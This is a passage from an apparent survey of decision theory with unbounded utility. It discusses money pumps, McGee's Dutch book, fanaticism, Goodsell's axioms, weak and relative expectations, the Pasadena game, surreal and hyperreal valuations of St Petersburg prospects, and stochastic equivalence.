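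Paying has a positive expected gain in each round, but the two payouts cancel, so a player who pays twice is certain to lose two cents. Arntzenius and colleagues think neither choice is irrational. The player loses only because they can't control what they will do later, and anyone who can commit in advance to refusing both offers should do so.

Russell and Isaacs answer that this defence has nothing to do with infinity. If it excuses the player, it also excuses people who violate the finite principle and cannot commit themselves in advance. The example also relies on memory loss, which can cause trouble for people with ordinary preferences too, whereas Lin loses without forgetting anything.

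The defence depends on the assumption that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for people who cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that this assumption has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it.

Following the countable principle can also cause a sure loss if utility is unbounded. In another version of the example, nobody learns what either ticket is worth. The owner of ticket A pays a cent to exchange it for B, then another cent to exchange B for A. By the countable principle, both trades look favourable, because the new ticket has a higher expected value whatever the old one is worth. DTU avoids this loss because the tickets have the same probabilities of being worth each amount, so neither is worth a cent more than the other. People with unbounded utilities therefore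 risk losing money whether or not they follow the countable principle. Russell and Isaacs can take this as a reason to limit utility.

### McGee's infinite set of bets

Arntzenius and colleagues have another defence, which does depend on infinity. In their example of Satan's apple, Eve has no best option. If every strategy is worse than some other, people can't be irrational merely for choosing one they could have improved on. But Lin has only three strategies in each story, and none is sure to turn out better than keeping ticket A without paying. Russell and Isaacs rely only on the rule that people should not choose a strategy that is dominated by an undominated one.

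The apple is closer to a puzzle that Vann McGee published in 1999. McGee constructed a *Dutch book* for people with unbounded utilities, which is a set of bets that each look acceptable to them but together guarantee a loss. In Arntzenius and colleagues' version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and a gambler can accept any of the following bets.

| Bet | Gambler loses | Gambler wins | Expected gain |
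|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if it comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if it comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if it comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

The list continues forever. Each bet has a positive expected gain, but a gambler who accepts them all always loses a dollar. If the first tails comes on toss 2, for example, the gambler wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3.

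The first n bets together have an expected gain of 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars. The gambler loses a dollar if tails first comes before toss n, wins 3 × 2ⁿ − 3 dollars if it first comes on toss n, and breaks even if it comes later. As n increases, the large win becomes larger and less likely. If the gambler accepts every bet, no toss brings the large win, and the expected gain falls from almost $2 to −$1.

Like Eve, the gambler can always improve on a finite set of bets by adding one more, but loses by accepting them all. This happens because the gambler judges infinitely many bets one at a time instead of comparing complete sets of them. Lin, by contrast, loses after only two decisions, and a single piece of news changes her mind. McGee's puzzle therefore neither strengthens the case against her nor excuses her.

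The puzzle may not depend on unbounded utility. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest splitting each bet into many small bets and giving each one to a different person. Each person risks a dollar for a chance of winning more than two, and the bets can be favourable even to people with bounded utilities. Yet together these people are certain to lose a dollar. A similar trick works without randomness. If infinitely many friends stand in a line and friend n gives $n to friend n − 1, every friend ends up a dollar richer.

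*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* considers whether cases like the apple undermine money pump arguments in general. In these cases, people who repeatedly use dominance reasoning are exposed to a money pump even though their preferences have no obvious defect. The paper examines solutions that appeal to binding or to how people deliberate, and concludes that if those fail, money pump arguments are invalid. Defenders of transitivity would then lose one of their usual arguments. If money pump arguments fail only when there are infinitely many choices, Lin's case would be unaffected.

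### Dutch books and countable additivity

Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, discusses McGee's bets in a separate debate about probabilities. *Countable additivity* is the rule that if infinitely many events E₁, E₂, E₃, … exclude each other, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose someone is certain that a lottery will draw a whole number but gives each number probability 0. They would pay $1 for a bet that pays $1 if any number comes up. They would also give away, for each number, a bet that pays $1 if that number comes up. Whichever number is drawn, they break even on the bet they bought and pay $1 on one of the bets they gave away.

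Richard Pettigrew objects that this does not prove such probabilities irrational, because McGee's bets guarantee a loss even to someone with countably additive probabilities for a fair coin. Lopez-Wild replies that we should consider only "mean-convergent" sets of bets, in which the expected value of the first n bets approaches the expected value of the whole set, and this excludes McGee's bets. He then argues that people who violate countable additivity are irrational, because they are exposed to losses that others can avoid.

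However, his condition seems to exclude the lottery bets as well. By the person's own probabilities, any finite number of those bets is worth $0, while the whole set is worth −$1. A condition from David Freedman's 2003 lecture notes, which Lopez-Wild also discusses, avoids this problem. It requires the total gain or loss from the first n bets to stay within the same limit for every n. The lottery bets satisfy it, but McGee's bets do not.

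With either condition, the result concerns how probabilities should add up and is not an argument for the countable sure-thing principle. Lin's probabilities for the coins are countably additive throughout, and her losses come from how she ranks gambles.

### Reflection and fanaticism

Russell proves a related result without assuming expected utility theory or totality: fanaticism is false if stochastic dominance and negative reflection are both true. *Fanaticism*, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, is the view that any chance, however small, can outweigh a sure good if the prize is large enough. *Negative reflection* is the principle that if X is not better than Y given any possible answer to some question, then X is not better than Y overall.

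In the proof, fanaticism leads to a St Petersburg game, which is better than any of its prizes. If X and Y are two independent games of this kind and Y's prizes are slightly better than X's, then Y is better than X by stochastic dominance. But every prize in Y is worse than playing X, so Y is not better than X given any result of Y. By negative reflection, Y is not better than X overall, which is a contradiction.

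In 2022 Hayden Wilkinson had used the same principle to argue for fanaticism. He considered someone who does not know how much good and bad there was in the ancient Indus Valley. If fanaticism is false, this uncertainty can make a long shot better than a safe option, even though the long shot would not be better given any particular history. Negative reflection rules this out, so Wilkinson concluded that fanaticism is true. Russell's theorem shows that his premises are inconsistent.

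Negative reflection is controversial because, together with stochastic dominance, it implies that any two outcomes can be ranked. But Russell can replace it with *positive reflection*, the part of the countable sure-thing principle that concerns "at least as good" rather than "strictly better". Positive reflection allows some outcomes to be incomparable, but it still rules out fanaticism by essentially the same argument. Even so, Russell is undecided about fanaticism, because the theories that reject it also have strange consequences.

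### What the countable principle allows

The countable principle rules out unbounded utility, but it doesn't require every utility to be a number within fixed limits. Russell and Isaacs give the example of Maggie, who can go to an aquarium, go to a park or stay at home. For her, the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, so she prefers whichever gamble has the higher chance of the aquarium and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. She would therefore take a 1% chance of the aquarium over a certain trip to the park. These preferences satisfy the countable principle, although ordinary numerical utilities cannot represent them.

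Russell proves a general version of this result for preferences that are transitive and total and depend only on probabilities. Such preferences satisfy the countable principle exactly when each outcome can be given a sequence of numbers between −1 and 1, possibly infinitely long, so that prospects are ranked by the expected value of the first number, with ties broken by the expected value of the second, then the third, and so on. If the Archimedean principle also holds, a single number is enough, and the theory becomes ordinary expected utility theory with bounded utility.

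The theorem allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others, but not an endless series in which each outcome is infinitely better than the last. A gamble with some chance of every outcome in such a series would be better than all of them, just as the St Petersburg prospect is better than all its prizes. The theorem does allow an endless series in which each outcome is infinitely better than the next. For example, someone can give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on, but cannot give each day's happiness absolute priority over that of the day before. Russell and Isaacs find this asymmetry surprising.

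Infinite values are also little help with the usual reasons for accepting unbounded utility. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that Methuselah would prefer any nonzero chance of extra life, however small, to a certain dollar, provided it was a chance of enough extra years. If no finite number of years is infinitely better than a dollar, his preferences violate the countable principle. Russell and Isaacs agree that his preferences seem perfectly reasonable, and say they are "not sure what to think". They think such cases are a reasonable ground for suspicion of the countable principle. But they worry that if we tolerate Methuselah's sure losses, we may have no good reason left to insist on expected utility theory in finite cases.

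## Ranking prospects whose expected utility is undefined

DTU ranks simple prospects by their expected utilities, but it leaves open many comparisons between infinite prospects. Some involve prospects with no expected utility, such as the Pasadena game. Others involve prospects with finite expected utilities, which most writers on unbounded utility use to rank them without further argument.

### A finite expected utility that DTU does not guarantee

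Take the gamble that yields utility n with probability 1/2ⁿ. Its expected utility is 2. Truncating it at a whole number t leaves the first t prizes unchanged and reduces all later ones to t. The unchanged prizes contribute 2 − (t + 2)/2ᵗ to the truncated expectation. The reduced ones have a total probability of 1/2ᵗ and contribute t/2ᵗ. The truncated expectation is therefore

2 − (t + 2)/2ᵗ + t/2ᵗ = 2 − 2¹⁻ᵗ.

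This is 1.5 at t = 2, 1.75 at t = 3 and about 1.998 at t = 10, but it never reaches 2. The ranking that Goodsell used to prove DTU consistent therefore places the gamble below a sure utility of 2 but above any smaller sure utility. The variant that ignores differences which shrink to zero makes the gamble exactly as good as a sure utility of 2. Both rankings satisfy DTU, so DTU's axioms neither imply full expected utility theory nor contradict it.

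Goodsell thinks we should not accept the full theory. The sure-thing principle lets us set aside one possible outcome at a time, so we can count 1/2 for the first prize, 1/2 for the second, 3/8 for the third, and so on. With a simple prospect, this process ends. Here some outcomes always remain. After ten steps, for example, there is still a 1/1,024 chance of a prize worth more than 10. To conclude that the total is 2, we need a principle that evaluates infinitely many outcomes at once. The most obvious one is the countable sure-thing principle, which DTU rejects.

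This objection undermines one argument for the full theory but doesn't show that the theory is false. A much weaker principle would also close the gap, namely that the value of the leftover part approaches zero as its expected utility does.

### Continuity conditions

*L1 continuity* is a principle of this kind. The distance between two prospects is the expected size of the difference in utility between their outcomes when those outcomes are matched as closely as possible. If a sequence of prospects gets arbitrarily close to X by this measure, and each of them is at least as good as Y, then X is also at least as good as Y. The same holds for "at most as good".

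To apply this to the gamble above, we can reduce every prize larger than N to N and then add 2¹⁻ᴺ to every prize, which gives a simple prospect with an expected utility of exactly 2. As N grows, its distance from the original gamble shrinks to zero, so the original is as good as a sure 2. Similar reasoning works for any prospect with a finite expected utility, so DTU and L1 continuity together imply the full theory. In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell calls L1 continuity a "very natural addition" to DTU, which is more favorable to the full theory than the dissertation is. L1 continuity does not give the St Petersburg prospect a value, because that prospect is infinitely far from every simple one.

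Wakker (1993) had already extended the classical theorems in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, using a condition called *truncation-continuity*. Under this condition, if a prospect X is better than some simple prospect, X must still be better after we lower all its utilities above some sufficiently high level to that level. Likewise, if X is worse than a simple prospect, it must still be worse after we raise all its utilities below some sufficiently low level to that level.

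The St Petersburg prospect meets this condition, because it is better than every simple prospect and, for any simple prospect, a high enough truncation of it is also better. But Wakker also assumes that every prospect under consideration is exactly as good as some simple prospect, which excludes the St Petersburg prospect. The same assumption excludes the ranking in which the gamble above falls just short of 2, since no simple prospect is exactly as good as the gamble in that ranking.

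Wakker's theorem covers many prospects with unbounded utility, such as those whose utilities follow a normal distribution, but only if their expected utilities are finite. In his view, Savage's theory limits utility mainly because it requires people to rank all prospects, and he knew of no "sensible" complete ordering of prospects with infinite or undefined expected utility. Goodsell's ultrafilter provides complete orderings that satisfy DTU, though nobody can fully specify one.

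### Rules for calculating

Most of the philosophers who responded to the Pasadena game took expected utility theory for granted and looked for ways to extend the calculation.

In 2008 Mark Colyvan proposed *relative expectation theory*, which compares two prospects by the expected value of the difference between them in each state. The Altadena game always pays one unit more than the Pasadena game, so the expected difference is 1 and Altadena is better. The theory also ranks some prospects when neither dominates the other. Suppose a St Petersburg player can give up one unit if the first toss lands tails, in return for three extra units if it lands heads. The expected difference is 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 3 = 1, so the player should accept. But the theory cannot compare two St Petersburg tickets that depend on separate coins, because the difference between them has no expected value.

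Easwaran introduced *weak expectations*, which give some prospects a value of their own, in *Strong and weak expectations* (2008). He suggested that the long-run payout of repeated plays may constrain the value of a single play. If a game has an ordinary expected value, the average payout converges to it with probability 1. The Pasadena game's average does not converge this way, because rare, enormous prizes keep shifting it. But for any margin, the probability that the average lies within that margin of ln 2 approaches 1 as the number of plays increases.

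A prospect has a weak expectation if its truncated expectations converge and the probability of a gain or loss larger than t, multiplied by t, shrinks to zero as t grows. In the Pasadena game, the nth prize has size 2ⁿ/n, and the chance of that prize or a later one is 2/2ⁿ. The product is 2/n, which shrinks to zero. In the alternating St Petersburg prospect, the nth prize has size 2ⁿ, so the product is always 2 and there is no weak expectation.

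Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, objects that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth, and supports this with a modified Pasadena game. The objection seems fair, since someone who will play only once has no long run to rely on.

Easwaran later considered *principal values*, which do not require large prizes to be so unlikely. We cut a prospect off at equal distances above and below zero and calculate the expectation of what is left. If this expectation converges as the cut-offs grow, its limit is the principal value. The symmetrical St Petersburg prospect has no weak expectation, but its gains and losses cancel at every cut-off, so its principal value is 0.

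The result can depend on how we treat outcomes beyond the cut-offs. Suppose we add one unit to every prize in the symmetrical prospect. If we leave out the outcomes beyond the cut-offs, then a cut-off of 1,024 includes the loss of 1,023 but not the gain of 1,025, and the total is about 1/2. At a cut-off of 2,000 it is about 1. As the cut-offs widen, the total keeps moving between these values, so the improved prospect has no principal value. If we instead count each outcome beyond a cut-off as equal to that cut-off, as truncated expectations do, the improved prospect is worth 1.

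*Decision Theory without Finite Standard Expected Value* (Vallentyne and Lauwers 2014) combines weak and relative expectations. For example, a St Petersburg ticket with an added Pasadena prize differs from a plain St Petersburg ticket by a Pasadena game, which has a weak expectation of ln 2.

Goodsell describes these rules as plausibly true but objects that they are not plausibly fundamental. It would be strange for a basic principle of decision theory to be a method for adding up an infinite series, especially when other methods are available. If one of the rules is correct, more basic principles should explain why.

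### Shifting, stretching and reversing

In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell proposes two such principles, the *affine symmetry principles*. The first is that shifting or stretching all utilities leaves the ranking of prospects unchanged. The second is that negating all utilities reverses it. Write aX + b for the prospect that yields utility ax + b whenever X yields utility x. Then for any positive number a and any number b,

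X ≿ Y exactly when aX + b ≿ aY + b, and

X ≿ Y exactly when −Y ≿ −X.

For example, suppose the outcomes Death, Coal, Cake and Heaven are spaced in the same proportions as Bread, Cake, Pie and Earthly Utopia. Take any two gambles over the first four outcomes, and replace Death with Bread, Coal with Cake, and so on. By the first principle, whichever gamble was better before is still better afterwards.

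The symmetry principles compare gambles over different outcomes, so they differ from the familiar point that the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, which is only about which numbers label the same outcomes. Easwaran argued for a similar constraint on the ground that utility has no fixed zero or unit. Goodsell thinks this argument also needs the assumption that the ranking of prospects depends only on probabilities and on the proportions between differences in value. If this assumption were false, some other, unrecognised feature of outcomes would have to affect the ranking.

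The symmetry principles follow from expected utility theory for simple prospects, but DTU does not imply them for infinite prospects. The alternating St Petersburg prospect has a truncated expectation of −1/3 at the truncation levels 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and so on. Doubling all its prizes changes this to −4/3 at the same levels, because truncating the doubled prizes at 1,024, for example, is the same as truncating the original ones at 512 and then doubling. Some ultrafilters count these levels as a large set. In the resulting rankings, the original prospect is better than −1/2 but the doubled one is worse than −1, which violates the first principle.

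A stronger principle, that doubling every prize doubles a prospect's value, leads to a contradiction. It implies that a coin toss between the doubled prospect and 0 is as good as the original prospect. But a St Petersburg ticket is itself a coin toss between utility 2 and a ticket with doubled prizes, so the principle implies that replacing the 2 with 0 would make no difference. The affine symmetry principles avoid this problem because they only concern how two prospects compare after the same change to both.

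### The value of the alternating prospect

The symmetry principles give the alternating St Petersburg prospect an exact value. Call it A. It pays −2 if the first toss lands tails. If the first toss lands heads, the remaining prizes are 4, −8, 16 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These are the prizes of A multiplied by −2, so A is a fair coin toss between −2 and −2A:

A = 1/2 (−2) + 1/2 (−2A).

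Suppose A is better than −1/2. Multiplying both by −2 reverses the ranking, so −2A is worse than 1. By independence, a coin toss between −2 and −2A is then worse than a coin toss between −2 and 1, which has an expected utility of −1/2. But the first coin toss is A, so A is worse than −1/2, which contradicts the supposition. If we suppose instead that A is worse than −1/2, the same steps imply that it is better. By totality, A is exactly as good as −1/2.

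Without totality, the argument shows only that A is neither better nor worse than −1/2. The argument also depends on the change of sign. The ordinary St Petersburg prospect is a coin toss between 2 and the same prospect with its prizes doubled. Doubling does not reverse any ranking, so this prospect can be better than every outcome without contradiction.

### From symmetry to relative expectations

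The symmetry principles also support Colyvan's rule. A coin toss between X + b and −X is symmetrical around b/2, so it is exactly as good as b/2. This implies that a toss between X + b and Y is as good as a toss between X and Y + b, so it doesn't matter which side receives the bonus b.

We can see why by mixing each toss in equal parts with the negation of the second toss. The mixture of the second toss and its negation is symmetrical around 0, so it is worth 0. The mixture containing the first toss is also worth 0, because an equal mixture of X + b and −X is worth b/2, and an equal mixture of Y and −(Y + b) is worth −b/2. By independence, the original tosses are equally good.

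This result fixes the value of the gamble that yields n with probability 1/2ⁿ, even without L1 continuity. The gamble is a coin toss between 1 and the same gamble with one unit added to each prize. Moving the extra unit to the other side of the toss gives a coin toss between 2 and the original gamble. The original gamble is therefore as good as a coin toss between 2 and itself, so by independence it is as good as 2.

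The St Petersburg player can give up one unit on tails to gain three on heads. Suppose a separate coin toss decides between this altered ticket and 0. Moving the changes from the ticket to the 0 side gives a toss between the plain ticket and a simple gamble that pays −1 or 3. That gamble is worth 1, which is more than 0, so the altered ticket is better than the plain one. The same method works whenever the difference between two prospects takes finitely many values. Goodsell uses it to derive a restricted form of relative expectation theory from DTU and the symmetry principles. The full form also covers differences with infinitely many values, and is equivalent to L1 continuity given the other principles. Colyvan's rule can also be derived using addition invariance, the principle that X ≿ Y exactly when X − Y ≿ 0.

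### The Pasadena and Arroyo prospects

With L1 continuity added, the Pasadena game is worth exactly ln 2. Goodsell proves this by comparing the game with Highland Park, a worse game with larger losses.

| Game | Chance 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasadena | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 | −32/3 |
| Highland Park | 2 | −4 | 8/3 | −16/3 | 32/5 | −64/5 |

The expected difference between the games is 1/2 + 1/12 + 1/30 + …, which adds up to ln 2. By relative expectation theory, Pasadena is therefore better than Highland Park by ln 2. To show that Pasadena is worth ln 2, we still need to show that Highland Park is worth 0.

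Each loss in Highland Park is twice as large as the gain before it and half as likely. The game is therefore worth 0 if doubling the gains and halving their probability leaves their value unchanged. The St Petersburg prospect shows that such a change does not always preserve value, so the proof must show that it does in this case. Let Q be the prospect of getting one of Highland Park's gains, with their relative chances unchanged. We can compare Q with a 1/4 chance of 4Q and otherwise 0. The second prize of Q lines up with the first prize of 4Q, the third with the second, and so on. The expected difference is 3/2 for the first prize of Q, minus a series of small differences that also add up to 3/2, so Q is as good as a 1/4 chance of 4Q.

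If Q were better than a 1/2 chance of 2Q, then doubling the prizes and halving the chances on both sides would make a 1/2 chance of 2Q better than a 1/4 chance of 4Q. Q would then be better than a 1/4 chance of 4Q, which is a contradiction. Supposing that Q is worse also leads to a contradiction. The gains and losses in Highland Park therefore balance exactly.

Alan Hájek had already noted that weak expectations and five other proposals give the Pasadena game the value ln 2. Their agreement is limited support for that value, since adding up the series in the order of the coin tosses also gives ln 2. The symmetry principles do not refer to any order of addition, so they provide more independent support.

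They also apply to a prospect that weak expectations cannot evaluate. Paul Bartha's Arroyo prospect pays 2 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/6, 4 with probability 1/12, −5 with probability 1/20, and so on. If we add 1/2 to each prize, the gains and losses match in size:

- There is a 1/2 chance of gaining 2.5 and a 1/6 chance of losing it. Cancelling these leaves a 1/3 chance of gaining 2.5.
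- There is a 1/12 chance of gaining 4.5 and a 1/20 chance of losing it, which leaves a 1/30 chance of gaining 4.5.

The parts that cancel are symmetrical around 0, so they are worth 0. The remaining gains have an expected utility of ln 2 + 1/2. Subtracting the added 1/2 gives the Arroyo prospect a value of ln 2. Goodsell calls the general form of this method *folded expectation theory*.

Goodsell proves that DTU, the symmetry principles and L1 continuity are jointly consistent. The proof starts from a partial ranking based on truncated expectations, which satisfies the symmetry principles but leaves some prospects unranked. It then adds comparisons that respect the symmetries until every prospect is ranked. The ultrafilter rankings cannot be used to prove this consistency, because they violate the principle about stretching. Goodsell leaves open whether the combined theory implies all of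 Easwaran's weak expectations or principal values.

### Surreal numbers as utilities

None of these methods gives the St Petersburg prospect a value, because it is better than every real number of units. An infinite value might work instead. The usual ∞ would give the plain ticket and the sweetened one the same value, but mathematicians have developed number systems that distinguish between different infinite values.

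Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, use the surreal numbers, which John Conway introduced in the 1970s. These numbers include all the real numbers as well as infinite and infinitely small ones, and all of them follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Conway defined each surreal number by a set of smaller numbers and a set of larger ones. For instance, ω is defined by the smaller numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no larger ones, while ω − 1 is defined by the same smaller numbers and the larger number ω.

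The table shows how this helps with some of Chen and Rubio's gambles, each of which has some chance of an infinitely good outcome.

| Gamble | Value using ∞ | Value using surreal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of the infinite good or nothing | ∞ | 0.5ω |
| Even chance of the infinite good or utility 10,000 | ∞ | 0.5ω + 5,000 |
| Even chance of the infinite good or utility −10,000 | ∞ | 0.5ω − 5,000 |
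| Even chance of the infinite good or an equal infinite loss | Undefined | 0 |
| 90% chance of the infinite good, 10% chance of the loss | Undefined | 0.8ω |

Chen and Rubio also prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in which both utilities and probabilities can be surreal. For example, a 1/ω chance of an outcome worth ω is worth 1. Surreal probabilities let them keep a form of the Archimedean principle even when one outcome is infinitely better than another. But they consider only finitely many states and leave infinite state spaces to future work. They can therefore evaluate gambles with infinitely good prizes, but not the St Petersburg game, which has infinitely many possible prizes, each of finite value.

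### The Extended Outcome Principle

Russell and Isaacs argue that no such future work can give the St Petersburg game a suitable value. Some prospects lack an equally good outcome only because nobody has created one. For example, a bet that pays a dollar if a die lands six is worth a sixth of a dollar to Lin, although no coin has that value. We can imagine an "extended outcome" worth exactly that much. The *Extended Outcome Principle* is that we can always add outcomes until every prospect is exactly as good as some outcome, while keeping independence and dominance.

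The St Petersburg game violates this principle, because a ticket is better than every finite prize but worse than any outcome that is better than all of those prizes. This holds whether the values are real, surreal or of some other kind.

Russell and Isaacs cite Chen and Rubio's theory as an example of an approach that cannot represent Lin's preferences. The argument limits what an infinite version of Chen and Rubio's theorem could achieve, but it does not refute the theorem, which concerns finite cases. Russell and Isaacs also prove that the Extended Outcome Principle is equivalent to independence for infinite mixtures, so anyone who keeps unbounded utility along with St Petersburg gambles has to give up both principles.

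### Ord's hyperreal expectations

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) assigns the St Petersburg game an infinite value anyway. He uses the hyperreal numbers, each of which is represented by an infinite sequence of real numbers. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if the set of positions where they agree is large, meaning that it belongs to a fixed ultrafilter. The hyperreal ω is represented by the sequence 1, 2, 3, … and is different from the surreal number ω.

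Ord assigns an infinite sum the hyperreal number represented by its running totals. To find a prospect's expected value, he adds up the contributions of the possible utilities in order of size. The St Petersburg game has no chance of paying 1, and its prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on each contribute 1, so the running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, and so on. These represent the whole-number part of log₂ ω. This number is infinite but tiny compared with ω, so any ordinary positive chance of an outcome worth ω is better than the game. A half chance of playing the game is worth half as much as playing it, as it should be.

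The formula can value the sweetened ticket below the plain one, which violates dominance because the sweetened ticket pays one unit more in every case. When the running total includes prizes up to utility 1,024, it is 10 for the plain ticket but only about 9.998 for the sweetened one, whose next prize is 1,025. The sweetened ticket therefore gets the lower value if the ultrafilter counts the powers of two as a large set. Ord prefers to assert only what holds for every ultrafilter, but then it is indeterminate which ticket is better. The alternating prospect is worth −1 or 0, again depending on the ultrafilter. Ord suggests that averaging over ultrafilters might remove such arbitrariness, but he has no satisfactory way to define the average.

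The formula also values a St Petersburg ticket with doubled prizes at 2v − 2 instead of 2v, where v is the value of the original ticket. Ord suggests another method, which arranges the states from worst to best and adds up utility over probability from 0 to 1. This ranks the sweetened ticket above the plain one and doubles a ticket's value when its prizes double. He hopes it might also make value proportional to probability. But no method can have both of these last two properties, because a St Petersburg ticket is a coin toss between 2 and a doubled ticket. If the doubled ticket were worth 2v, the original would have to be worth 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 2v = 1 + v, and no hyperreal number equals itself plus one.

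Ord accepts that Russell and Isaacs's argument applies to his theory. His best guess is that in infinite cases we should give up the idea that a prospect can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. DTU gives up this idea too, but Ord's theory may have to give up more. He also uses hyperreals to evaluate lives and histories that last forever. Suppose an endless life contains one unit of utility in each of the years 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and none in other years. Its running totals are the same as those of the St Petersburg ticket, so his theory gives the life and the ticket equal value. Yet the life is better than any prize the ticket could pay. Treating the life and the ticket as equally good therefore violates statewise dominance, and Ord counts preserving that principle as an advantage of hyperreals over ∞.

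Ord considers denying that a sure outcome can have an infinite value as small as the ticket's. The ticket would then rank above every finite outcome and below every infinite one, and dominance would no longer rule out its value. But an endless life in which good years become increasingly rare seems to have an infinite value that small, so he thinks this solution would make it harder to treat infinite gambles and infinite futures in the same way.

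That drawback does not arise for someone interested only in gambles with finite prizes. Goodsell's proof that DTU is consistent already assigns each prospect a hyperreal number, represented by the prospect's truncated expectations, and the resulting ranking satisfies dominance. Russell and Isaacs's argument does not rule out this use of infinite numbers, because no outcome has an infinite value. The number assigned to a St Petersburg ticket shows how the ticket compares with other gambles, but still no sure outcome would be a fair exchange for it.

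## Letting prospects with the same probabilities differ in value

Colyvan's rule compares two prospects by the expected value of the difference between them, so it gives no verdict when that difference has no expected value. In *Preference for Equivalent Random Variables* (2009), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane extended the idea by treating the difference as a prospect itself, which people can compare with getting nothing even if it has no expected value. They conclude that stochastic equivalence is false, because two prospects can give the same probabilities to the same utilities without being equally good.

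The prospect X − Y yields, in each state, the utility of X minus the utility of Y, which amounts to receiving what X yields and giving up what Y yields. *Coherent indifference* is the principle that if X ∼ Y, then X − Y ∼ 0. Goodsell quotes Seidenfeld and colleagues' reason for it, which is that if two prospects are equally good, "there is no value in selling one for gaining the other".

Goodsell thinks this motive also supports a stronger principle, *addition invariance*, which says that X ≿ Y exactly when X − Y ≿ 0. If giving up Y to get X is worth something, X must be better than Y. Equivalently, X ≿ Y exactly when X + Z ≿ Y + Z, so adding the same prospect to both never changes their ranking. Although the first version mentions 0, the principle remains equivalent whatever zero and unit of utility we choose.

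### Three tickets with the same probabilities

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, which takes n tosses, and then tosses a second fair coin once. There are three tickets:

- W is an ordinary St Petersburg ticket, which pays 2ⁿ.
- X₁ pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the second coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails.
- X₂ pays 2 if the second coin lands heads and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it lands tails.

All three have a 1/2 chance of paying 2, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8, and so on. X₁, for example, pays 2 if the second coin lands tails. It pays 4 if that coin lands heads and n is 1, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

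| n | W | X₁ and X₂ (in either order) | X₁ + X₂ | 2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 and 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 and 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 and 2 | 18 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 and 2 | 34 | 32 |

However the coins land, X₁ and X₂ together pay exactly 2 more than two copies of W. The contradiction follows in four steps:

1. By stochastic equivalence, X₁ ∼ W and W ∼ X₂.
2. By coherent indifference, X₁ − W ∼ 0 and W − X₂ ∼ 0.
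3. By transitivity, X₁ − W ∼ W − X₂.
4. By coherent indifference again, (X₁ − W) − (W − X₂) ∼ 0.

The prospect in the last step is X₁ + X₂ − 2W, which is a sure utility of 2. A sure 2 would therefore be as good as 0, which violates dominance. Goodsell thinks we can't give up transitivity or dominance, so we have to give up either stochastic equivalence or coherent indifference.

Those who keep stochastic equivalence must accept that exchanging one ticket for an equally good one can be worth something. DTU and the affine symmetry principles together imply that X₁ − W, the net result of exchanging W for X₁, is worth exactly 1. It yields a gain of 2ⁿ if the second coin lands heads and a loss of 2ⁿ − 2 if it lands tails. This is the symmetrical St Petersburg prospect, which is worth 0, with every loss reduced by 2, and the reduction applies half the time. Someone who owns nothing should therefore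 be willing to give up as much as one unit for the right to collect X₁'s prize and hand over W's, even though someone who already owns W gains nothing by exchanging it for X₁.

Those who keep addition invariance must say which tickets differ in value. Goodsell shows that the principle is consistent with any one of the equalities X₁ ∼ W, X₂ ∼ W and X₁ ∼ X₂, but not with any two of them. If X₁ is as good as W, then X₂ is two units better than W, although X₁ and X₂ differ only in which face of the second coin wins the large prize. It seems less arbitrary to treat X₁ and X₂ as equally good, in which case, given totality, each is one unit better than W.

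It also fits the earlier comparison of the First-Toss and Second-Toss prospects. If we treat the first toss as the "second coin", First-Toss is X₁ and Second-Toss is W. First-Toss was better by one unit given every result of the later tosses, and now it can be better by one unit overall. But we still have to give up the countable sure-thing principle, because the argument from two separate St Petersburg games does not use stochastic equivalence.

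### A gamble worth more than its expected utility

The second result of Seidenfeld and colleagues concerns gambles with finite expected utilities. Let G be the earlier gamble that pays n with probability 1/2ⁿ and has an expected utility of 2. Its truncated versions are no better than G and can have values as close to 2 as we like, so G can't be worth less than 2 by any finite amount. But dominance and addition invariance allow G to be worth 3. No simple gamble is certain to pay at least as much as G, because G's prizes have no upper limit.

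If G is worth more than 2, some gamble with the same probabilities must have a different value. To show this, we can again use a second coin. G₁ pays n + 1 if that coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, and G₂ does the reverse. Both have the same probabilities as G, and in every state

G₁ + G₂ = G + 2.

If all three gambles are worth v, then v + v = v + 2, so v = 2. If G is worth 3, then G₁ and G₂ are worth 5 in total, so they can't both be worth 3.

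L1 continuity avoids this problem by making every prospect with a finite expected utility worth exactly its expected utility. Stochastic equivalence then holds for all such prospects, but W, X₁ and X₂ can still differ in value. Even without L1 continuity, addition invariance implies stochastic equivalence for simple prospects.

### What addition invariance explains

Addition invariance implies several principles that other theories have to assume separately. Goodsell combines it with transitivity, statewise dominance, totality for simple prospects, and the assumption that a 1/x chance of utility x is as good as utility 1 for certain.

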